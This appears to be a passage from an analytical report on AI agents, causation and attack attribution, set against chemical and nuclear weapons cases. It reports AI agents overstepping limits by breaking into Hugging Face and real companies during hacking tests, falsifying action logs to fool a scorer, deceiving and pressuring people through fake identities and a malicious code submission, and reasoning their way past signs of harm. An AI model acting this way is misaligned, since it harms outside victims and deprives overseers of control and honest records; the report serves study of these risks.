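| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training |
| June 27 | A security alert goes off. Staff on call trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that there is no need to stop it |
| July 4–7 | Agents overload an internal service until it fails. OpenAI finds that they had taken administrator rights, makes repairs and resumes testing |
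| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model is behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compare notes and conclude that they are probably investigating the same incident |
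| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

On July 17, then, the company whose agents had carried out the attack was asking Hugging Face about it as a possible fellow victim. Hugging Face did not know the source of the attack either. In its disclosure, which Willison quotes, it considered two explanations, that the attacker had defeated the safeguards of a commercial model or had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In both cases, Hugging Face assumed that somebody was attacking it on purpose. It reported the attack to the police.

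People could have stopped the agents at several points. OpenAI had software that monitors models' chains of thought but did not run it on these tests. It now estimates that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that its models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. These findings support the critics who object to the word "rogue" and want investigators to look at management. But they concern failures to prevent the attack, and nobody at OpenAI could have called it off because nobody there knew it was happening.

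### Anthropic's search through its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own model, Claude, had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

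On September 9, Anthropic published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. After finding it, the company scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What people ordered | How a real organization became the victim | Response to signs that the target was real |
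|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application | A real company had nearly the same name | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company | A security firm's computer installed a booby-trapped package that the model had published | Briefly considered that the internet was real, decided it was a simulation and continued |
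| Internal research model | Break into machines built for the exercise | The machines shut down, so the model scanned about 9,000 other targets | Eventually recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Break into a machine built for the exercise | The model accidentally cut off its own target and looked elsewhere | Almost always treated the systems as part of the exercise, and continued until its budget ran out |

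In all four cases, people ordered the attack and named a fictional victim, but the model found the real victim and the way in through its own search. The Opus 4.7 case is the closest to ordinary mistaken identity. The model took passwords and several hundred rows of data from the real company, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 planned to publish a software package containing hidden code and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to publish, so it looked for a phone number to sign up with, but it failed to get the money to pay for one. It then found a free email provider with fewer sign-up requirements and put the package on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now thinks that all 15 belonged to security firms that install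 new packages to check them for malicious code.

Up to this point, the attack resembles the release of sarin at Matsumoto, where the wind determined who breathed it in. According to Anthropic, Claude "did not even know the company existed" when it published the package. Unlike a gas, however, the model could take further action against those it reached. When one firm's scanner leaked its login details, the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

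The first two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The methods were mostly basic, such as guessing weak passwords, and might not have stood out among the attacks that any company online receives. Anthropic had not noticed either. The January intrusion stayed undiscovered until August, and Anthropic might have taken much longer to look without OpenAI's disclosure.

### Misconfiguration or misconduct

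In July Anthropic described the intrusions as more of an operational failure, in how people had set up and run the tests, than an alignment failure. An alignment failure would mean that the model's conduct was at fault because it departed from what its developers want. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told something false. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a model that believes it has no internet access may reasonably treat a real website as part of the exercise. Many outsiders agreed. The experts in Simmons (2026), *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, concluded that organizations need better operational controls. Even after the September analysis, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stated that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out."

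By then Anthropic had largely abandoned its first interpretation. It concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and for recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic's main evidence comes from reruns of the incidents, in which researchers returned to a chosen moment in the record, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, they added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. In another test, researchers showed fresh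 copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies classified 79 percent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the system as real after only 1 percent of its actions.

These results are hard to explain as an innocent mistake. If the model had acted on a false belief about the simulation, weakening that belief should have changed what it did. But only telling it outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22 percent of reruns.

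Opus 4.7 made a different error, which concerned permission. It didn't claim that the company was fictional, so extra evidence that the company was real made no difference. It acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unmodified reruns. When researchers added a banner forbidding access, it did so in only 23 percent, and mostly just read pages. A direct note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

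The internal research model had looked best in July, when Anthropic presented its decision to stop as a hopeful sign. That decision may have been luck. When researchers reran the same moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same chance, independently of what came before, the chance of stopping within *n* such stretches would be

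1 − 0.945ⁿ

which is about 49 percent after 120 actions and 90 percent after 400. But a model that has just justified continuing may be likely to do so again, in which case the chance could stay low for much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The operational reading also has some support. All three models mostly stopped when told plainly that the target was real or off limits, and Anthropic thought in July that a clearer prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. But instructions can lose their effect as a run continues. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A sentence at the top of the prompt might therefore have done less than Anthropic hoped, although the researchers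 tested reminders inserted midway through an attack, when the model already had some momentum.

The experiments have other weaknesses. The reruns start from a record that already contains misbehavior, which may encourage more, and Anthropic relied on AI models to classify many of the results. The company was also studying its own product, though its conclusion was less flattering than its first one. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

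The two readings are compatible because they explain different links in the causal chain. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The models' conduct explains what happened to those systems afterwards. The operational reading is much weaker for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had to defeat the barriers around them, whereas Claude found an open path. OpenAI's agents also had narrower instructions. One wrote that the user had asked it to exploit the target, "not external HF." This partly answers Higgins's complaint that OpenAI does not appear to have forbidden attacks on outside servers.

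Safety rules for AI tests are probably the right remedy for these particular intrusions, just as governments use safety rules to deal with chemical leaks. A defender of the older policies could add that the intrusions were accidents too, and that no one concludes the theory of deterrence has failed when a leaking plant harms neighbors whom nobody chose. Unlike a leak, though, an intrusion can look deliberate. Hugging Face saw an intruder steal credentials, move from server to server and adapt when something failed, and it reasonably took this for a deliberate attack. If the same thing happened to a defense ministry during a crisis, officials might have to respond before anybody could tell them it was an accident.

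### Whether the models had aims of their own

Anthropic found no sign in any of its four incidents that Claude was pursuing a goal beyond the exercise, coordinating with other agents or trying to evade oversight. Two of the models also quit or tried to quit, which makes it unlikely that they wanted to break into companies for their own reasons. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so was broken. When researchers gave the internal research model a working way to quit, it did so in every rerun, within four turns of the point where it had lost its target.

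The OpenAI case is less clear-cut. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm." Others risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about tricking the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nearly everything they did can be traced to wanting to pass the test, in the limited sense in which a mouse wants cheese.

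That finding deserves some caution. The records were so long that the reviewers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of them. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates the review covered and could redact unpublished information, though the reviewers say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

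The incidents also provide little evidence about agents that nobody has told to hack. Every agent in the July attack and in Anthropic's four cases had been told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulation that recreates the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two later Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The simulation also draws on a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 tried to act through people as well as software.

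In one small case in OpenAI's technical report, even the first link, the order to attack something, was missing. On May 13, during training, an agent working on a task unrelated to hacking needed a protein database file that it could not find. It guessed that the file might be on Hugging Face and used a stranger's leaked login to look for it there. The report doesn't describe any damage, and using a leaked login is much less serious than taking over 41 servers.

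## Harm done through human intermediaries

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anybody's help. But much of the harm that weapons policy aims to prevent happens outside computers and requires somebody to carry, open or release something. An AI agent can't do that itself, but it can write to people, pay them and lie to them. A human intermediary is a person who carries out a step in someone else's plan, knowingly or not. Using an intermediary once again gives governments a person to screen, frighten or arrest, but how much that helps depends on what the person knows.

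### Four kinds of intermediary

A knowing accomplice understands the aim and helps anyway, like the five Aum members who pierced the bags on the subway. A paid contractor does one job that looks ordinary, such as selling chemicals to what seems to be a normal company. A deceived helper performs the harmful act but believes a false story about it. A persuaded person did not want to do harm until somebody talked them into it.

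| | What the person knows | Where the plan can fail | Does the person count as a cause of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing accomplice | The aim and their own part in it | They refuse, tell the police, or confess after an arrest | Yes |
| Paid contractor | One harmless-looking step | They do the job badly, or find the order odd and ask about it | No, unless they guessed the purpose and carried on |
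| Deceived helper | A false account of what they are doing | They see through the story or mention it to somebody who does | Physically yes, but the law treats them as an instrument of the deceiver |
| Persuaded person | The aim, which they now share | They were never fully convinced, or change their minds | Yes |

Real people move between these rows. A contractor who suspects something and avoids asking is partway to being an accomplice.

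### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On February 13, 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport and rubbed VX, a nerve agent more toxic than sarin, on his face. He died on the way to the hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah of Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong of Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank for a video show, and that men had been paying them for weeks to play similar tricks on strangers. Four North Korean men whom the police suspected of directing them flew out of Malaysia the same day.

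If the two women who carried out the attack told the truth, they were the only people in the chain who did not know its purpose. Other people ordered the killing, made the VX, brought it to the airport, and recruited and coached the women. The United States concluded that the North Korean government was responsible, which North Korea denied.

No court decided whether to believe the women. Prosecutors pointed to security footage that showed the women hurrying to wash their hands, and in 2018 the judge found enough evidence to order them to present a defense. In 2019 the prosecution dropped the murder charge against Aisyah and accepted Doan's guilty plea to the lesser crime of causing hurt, and both women were free by May.

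Deceiving the women protected the plotters from a risk Aum had faced, that an accomplice would refuse to take part. The cult member who left the botulinum toxin out of the sprayers could refuse because he knew what they were for, but a woman who thinks she is holding baby oil has no reason to. However, people who don't know they have committed a crime don't hide, and the police arrested Doan two days later at the same airport. The recruiters also had to meet the women and be near the scene, so investigators were able to identify them from security cameras and travel records.

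People therefore used unwitting intermediaries long before AI agents existed. With an agent, the recruiter would not have to be a person. The agent could find the women, invent the video show and coach them by message without appearing on camera, and it could try the same story on hundreds of people at once. It could also do this in pursuit of some other goal, without any person having decided that somebody should be hurt.

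The AI agent would still need VX, and recruiting people by message does not make nerve agents easier to produce. Such recruitment matters more for plans with ordinary physical steps, like plugging a device into an office network or reading a script to a switchboard operator.

### When a person's act breaks the causal chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the classic account of intermediaries in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They asked why courts and ordinary speakers call one event the cause of a harm when many other events were also necessary. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken at the edge of a forest. If a breeze then fans the flames and the forest burns, he caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours gasoline on them, the stranger caused it.

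In *Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré argue that a later act breaks the causal chain if it is "free, deliberate and informed" and done by another person who means to bring about the harm. Wind doesn't break the chain, and neither does the act of a person who is deceived, coerced or too young to understand. Lawyers call such a person an innocent agent.

Two English cases illustrate the rule. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and told her it was medicine for the mother's baby. The nurse left it on a shelf, where a small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court upheld the mother's conviction for murder, even though she had not planned for the child to give the poison. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man handed a prepared syringe of heroin to an adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords ruled that the supplier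 was not guilty of manslaughter, because the user had made a free and informed choice.

Hart and Honoré held that persuading someone to act differs from causing a physical event, since the listener still decides. The law can punish the persuader for instigating a crime, but the person who commits it counts as its cause. Threats are different, because someone under serious coercion does not act freely.

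Suppose a company tells an AI agent to restore its access to a customer's records. Nobody mentions hiring anyone, but the agent pays a courier to replace a "faulty" router in a hospital basement, and the hospital's network fails. The courier is an innocent agent, so under Hart and Honoré's rule we look to whoever used her, which here is a piece of software instead of the group of men with false names in the Kim case.

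A court could then apply the rule in two ways. On a literal reading, only human beings can break a causal chain, so the agent's choice would be like the breeze, and the chain would run back to the company. Because it intended no harm, the company resembles the man with the cigarette, who causes a fire by carelessness, and not the mother with the laudanum. Alternatively, the court could treat the agent's choice like a free human act, since the agent selected the means and had information that the company lacked. The chain would then stop at the agent, which nobody can punish.

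The literal reading is better. Hart and Honoré gave free human acts their special role because people hold one another responsible for them, and nobody can yet hold software responsible. Hart and Honoré also let an extraordinary coincidence break the causal chain, so the company has one other argument, that nobody would have expected the agent to hire a courier. That argument has become less convincing since the summer of 2026, when an AI model tried to use a stranger in a similar way.

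### The fake accounts of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs hacking exercises like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Nine of that model's 43 runs were affected, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

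*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes the most serious run in detail. Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target installed software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there that was unrelated to the exercise. A maintainer must approve changes to such a project. The model opened an account, hid its location with the anonymity network Tor, submitted a change containing malicious code and emailed the maintainer to urge approval. It also created several fake identities to add to the pressure.

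The maintainer was meant to be a deceived helper, who would let an attacker in, believing the work was routine. Such plans usually fail because someone grows suspicious, as a member of the public did here. That person opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 responded by calling the problem an "honest mistake," pretending to fix it and trying to add the code again. UK AISI reports that the model also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

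Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but its instructions did not rule out social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but the model also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. The institute found no resulting harm. Its staff noticed the behavior only on July 28, three days after it began, when an alarm detected the Tor traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute concluded that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" had separated success from failure in several cases.

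### Whether the model took the maintainer for a real person

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas," so it might have believed they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation on the institute's behalf in October (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took the condensed history the model was working from just before it submitted its malicious code, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with software simulating the internet, or asked it questions about the maintainer.

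After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

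Innocent confusion is a poor explanation here, as it was in Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents. Interviewing a model to test whether it might recruit people could also miss the risk, since Mythos 5 would have given good answers. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid favored continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning," but admit that they have only indirect evidence of how training produced it.

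Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarize Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reports that, according to the institute's findings, this model at one point seemed to refuse, writing that it would not help with social engineering, and then resumed its summary.

To test whether the case was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four did so in 1 percent or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs the model stated that the results it saw were fabricated. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, too, created fake identities.

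According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped its newer models do so much better, while the institute can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognized a test. The institute's caution is justified, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs and the newer models raised it much more often. A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account.

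At least one agent has pressured a person outside a test environment. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him. Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which he did not do.

### How well AI persuades

The AISI incident shows that a model may try to manipulate somebody, but not how often it would succeed. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. Almost 77,000 people in Britain gave their opinion on a political issue, and many then discussed it with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing it to use better tactics made it up to 27 percent more persuasive.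 Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and their claims were more often false than those of less persuasive models.

These effects amounted to several points on a 100-point scale of opinion, and shifting someone's view of housing policy by a few points is very different from persuading them to poison a stranger. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested something a little closer to behavior in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. About 1,200 people took a quiz with money at stake while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them toward particular answers. They followed the model's suggestions almost eight percentage points more often than the human persuaders' suggestions, even though the human persuaders earned a bonus for success.

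Deceiving someone into taking a small step requires less persuasion. In a 2024 study, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues emailed links to 101 volunteers who didn't know the study was about phishing. Twelve percent clicked the link in an ordinary spam message. When an AI system researched each person online and wrote the email without human help, 54 percent clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts. The sample was small and clicking a link is trivial, but what deceived helpers have to do is often trivial too. All three studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

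In the worst known case of an AI encouraging violence, the chatbot did hardly any persuading. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot girlfriend, which said it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin. But Chail had brought the idea to the chatbot. A system that started with its own plan would have to find people like him, and an agent that can talk to millions of people could succeed without persuading most of them. This possibility is concerning, but none of the experiments measured it.

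### Agents that hire people

In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, to get him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The testers had to do much of the practical work for it. By February 2026, a website called RentAHuman offered agents a way to hire people directly and hold the payment until the job was done. The platform reported more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, a figure repeated in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

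There has been much less work than that number suggests. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's two-day search for jobs there, which earned him or her nothing. But Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, refers to experiments such as an AI-managed laundromat.

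*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) has the best data, covering all 303 job advertisements visible on the site on February 20. Software had posted 99 of them. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent, but by any of them employers had filled fewer than 3 percent of the roughly 12,000 places on offer.

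Several of the jobs would fit a scheme in which each contractor sees only one harmless-looking step. An automated system posted seven advertisements for workers to call a particular organization and report what they learned to a web address. An account named "Clawdia" posted a job delivering a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another job, from an unidentified employer, was to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them in person. Any of these might be innocent, and a worker would have no way to tell. The site labeled 300 of the 303 employers "human," including all 99 that had used software to post.

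Posting a job through software doesn't prove that an AI made the decision, and Mehta and Deshkumar say a person may have been behind any of these accounts. The clearly abusive jobs they found, such as creating email accounts in bulk or impersonating a programmer in job interviews, look like ordinary human fraud. No documented case so far shows an AI agent hiring somebody, on its own initiative, for a step in a serious attack.

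### The objection that every person is a safeguard

People ask questions, talk to their friends and go to the police, so an agent that needs help from five people gives each of them a chance to stop it. An agent that works through software avoids this risk. The AISI incident supports this objection, since two strangers stopped a model that the institute's monitoring had missed for days.

The strength of the safeguard can be estimated with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that an agent contacts people one at a time to fill a role. Each person accepts with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. If a single report ends the plan, the chance of filling *n* roles before anyone reports is

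(*a* / (*a* + *r*))ⁿ

If an agent is open about a violent aim, and 1 percent of the people it approaches accept while 5 percent report it, its chance of filling one role before someone reports it is one in six. Its chance of filling five is about one in 7,800. If it instead divides the plan into errands that look harmless, so that 20 percent accept and 0.1 percent report it, its chance of filling all five roles rises to about 98 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the objection is strong for accomplices and weak for contractors and deceived helpers, who don't know what they are helping to do.

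The formula also assumes that a report ends the plan. When an outsider exposed Mythos 5's code, the model kept trying and considered using a new identity. A human recruiter who learns that someone has told the police may fear prison and stop, but an exposed agent loses only an account. On the other hand, the formula counts only reports made during recruitment, and deceived people may still talk later. After Kim's death, Malaysian police reconstructed much of the plot from the women's accounts.

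Even people who know what is planned don't always report it. In March 2024 a group of British men burned down a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organizer, Dylan Earl, had taken instructions over Telegram from accounts linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Police caught the men, and Earl received a 17-year sentence in 2025. A jury also convicted an acquaintance who had learned of a further plot and told nobody. The case shows that strangers can recruit arsonists by text message alone, and that amateurs recruited this way are fairly easy to catch.

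Human safeguards therefore work best when people can tell what they are asked to join. Online marketplaces could help by telling workers when an employer is using software and by screening the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on the 303 advertisements, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules caught 51 suspicious jobs and flagged only one harmless job. A careful agent could reword its advertisement to get past them, and no such rule would catch a request to deliver an ordinary package to an ordinary address.

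## Tracing an attack to its source

Malaysian police could work out much of the plot against Kim Jong-nam because they could trace the people involved through their faces, passports and plane tickets. Nuclear and chemical weapons also leave evidence in their materials and in the missiles or aircraft that deliver them. Once investigators know who made and held such a weapon, they can usually assume that the same people decided to use it. An AI agent leaves less physical evidence, and its owner may not have decided to carry out the attack.

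### Nuclear weapons

Satellites can show where a missile came from before it lands. American warning satellites carry two infrared sensors, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System*. One scans the Earth continuously for launches, and operators can point the other at areas of interest and revisit them quickly. The satellites detect possible launches onboard and also send the raw data to the ground, where analysts can examine the same scene.

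A state that wanted to stay anonymous would have to deliver its bomb covertly, perhaps in a shipping container. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) distinguishes between deterring open and hidden attacks. Early warning and the threat of a counterstrike deter an open attack, but deterring a hidden one requires the ability to find out who was responsible.

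Part of that ability comes from studying the bomb's material. Plutonium atoms come in several versions, or isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons. The mix depends on the reactor that made the plutonium and on how long the fuel stayed inside. One isotope also works as a clock. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 within about 14.3 years, and chemists remove the americium when they purify plutonium, which sets the clock to zero. If a sample contains *R* atoms of americium-241 for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since purification is approximately

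*t* = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + *R*) years

With *R* = 0.5, the sample is about 8.4 years old, so it can't have come straight from a plant that stopped purifying plutonium 20 years ago.

Forensic analysis of a nuclear explosion can take months. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 study by an American Physical Society and AAAS group that included former weapons scientists, estimates that investigators would know within an hour that an explosion was nuclear. They would need hours to days to tell whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, up to months to establish the material's age and history, and weeks to months to reconstruct the design. The results can identify a country only if investigators have data to compare them with, and in 2008 much of that data was in other countries' archives. The National Academies found that by 2021 American capabilities had improved but were still short of resources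 in most areas.

Political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the debate pays too much attention to laboratories. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), they asked whether a state could give a bomb to terrorists and remain anonymous. Nobody has data on nuclear terrorism, so they looked at ordinary terrorist attacks. Governments traced roughly three-quarters of those that killed 100 or more people, and 36 of the 37 that killed at least ten people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press credit phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants and tips from allies. They argue that finding the state behind the group should also be easy, because most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material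 to make one.

Their argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, though the 97 percent figure comes from only 37 attacks and measures how often governments settled on a culprit, not how often they were right. A reader of the 2013 article also asked how many cases relied on the group's own admission. But a nuclear explosion would set off a far larger investigation than any of those attacks did, with far fewer suspects.

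### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2018 its member states instructed its staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The first report by the resulting team, OPCW (2020), covers three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine.

Syria made its sarin by mixing two components, one of which is called DF. The way DF is made determines which impurities it contains. An earlier investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations had found one impurity, phosphorus hexafluoride, both at the site of another sarin attack and in samples kept from Syria's declared stockpile. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*, the investigators came to treat this impurity as a marker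 of Syrian production.

In its Ltamenah investigation, the OPCW team had a laboratory make sarin from two samples of Syria's DF and, for comparison, from one of the laboratory's own. The resulting chemicals strongly matched those from the attack sites. The team knew of no other state or group that made sarin this way.

The team also tested whether someone had planted the evidence to frame the Syrian government. It found traces of sarin's ingredients inside two filling plugs from a bomb. Specialists had considerable difficulty opening the plugs, so it was very unlikely that anyone had added the chemicals afterwards. Besides the chemistry, the team had evidence that a Su-22 jet left Shayrat airbase at 5:36 on the morning of the second sarin attack, shortly before the bomb fell. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in the area.

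Chlorine is harder to trace because factories all over the world use it to purify water and make paper. The team concluded that no single chemical would identify the source of a particular chlorine cloud. To trace the attack on Ltamenah's hospital, the team relied on the design of the gas cylinder, the size of the hole in the roof, and witnesses who had watched the helicopter.

Investigations like these can take years. OPCW (2026) attributes a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita to the Syrian air force more than nine years after it happened. Investigators reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They also had the Syrian government's help for the first time, because the new authorities gave them full access after the president fled in December 2024. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors have since recovered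 dozens of munitions that the old government never declared. That government had told the OPCW that by November 2013 it had either destroyed its stock of the type of bomb used at Ltamenah or used it up as conventional weapons.

The OPCW never found the orders for the Ltamenah attacks. It reasoned that such strategic operations happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it couldn't establish the specific chain of command. It also considered whether Syria had lost control of its weapons, but found nothing to support this. The Syrian authorities had insisted that they always had full control.

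The attack is strong evidence of an order because preparing and delivering a sarin bomb takes several people. They have to mix the components, fill the bomb, load it onto a jet and fly the jet to the target. According to the OPCW's information, former members of the unit that mixed and filled Syria's chemical weapons were at the airbase that month. It is hard to imagine all these people doing their jobs on the same morning by accident. If one piece of software could do all their jobs, the attack itself would be much weaker evidence of an order.

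### Cyberattacks

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, whereas many people assume that technical clues either reveal who broke into a computer or lead to a dead end. At the tactical level, technicians study how the intruder got in. At the operational level, analysts combine technical and other evidence to work out the attack's overall design and profile the attacker. At the strategic level, officials decide who was responsible and why. An investigation can begin at any level, since an intelligence tip may come before anyone notices a strange file.

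Analysts usually become less certain as the questions become more political. Files on a server may show exactly which flaw an intruder used, but they rarely show a motive, so analysts have to propose motives and test them against whatever else they know.

Rid and Buchanan also write that "attribution is what states make of it." How hard investigators work depends largely on the amount of damage, and a company that has lost nothing obvious may not investigate at all. This fits Lieber and Press's finding that governments trace deadlier attacks more often. Both results are more reassuring about disasters than about small harms. The first two organizations that Claude entered during Anthropic's tests hadn't noticed the intrusion. An agent that did a little damage in thousands of places might do a great deal in total before anyone investigated seriously.

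Acting through someone who may exceed instructions isn't new either. *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses states that hide their part in an intrusion by delegating it to outsiders, and the danger that the usual technical methods will then identify the wrong culprit. A hired hacker who goes further than his employer wanted poses much the same problem as an AI agent. But police can arrest the hacker and ask what his employer told him to do, and he may answer in exchange for a shorter sentence.

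### Four questions about an agent

After an attack by an AI agent, investigators need to know which machine it came from, which model chose the actions, who the principal was (the person, company or state the agent was acting for), and whether the principal ordered the attack. Attackers can mislead them by using somebody else's account, by running an open-weight model, which they can do without involving its developer, or by planting evidence to make someone else look guilty, known as a false flag.

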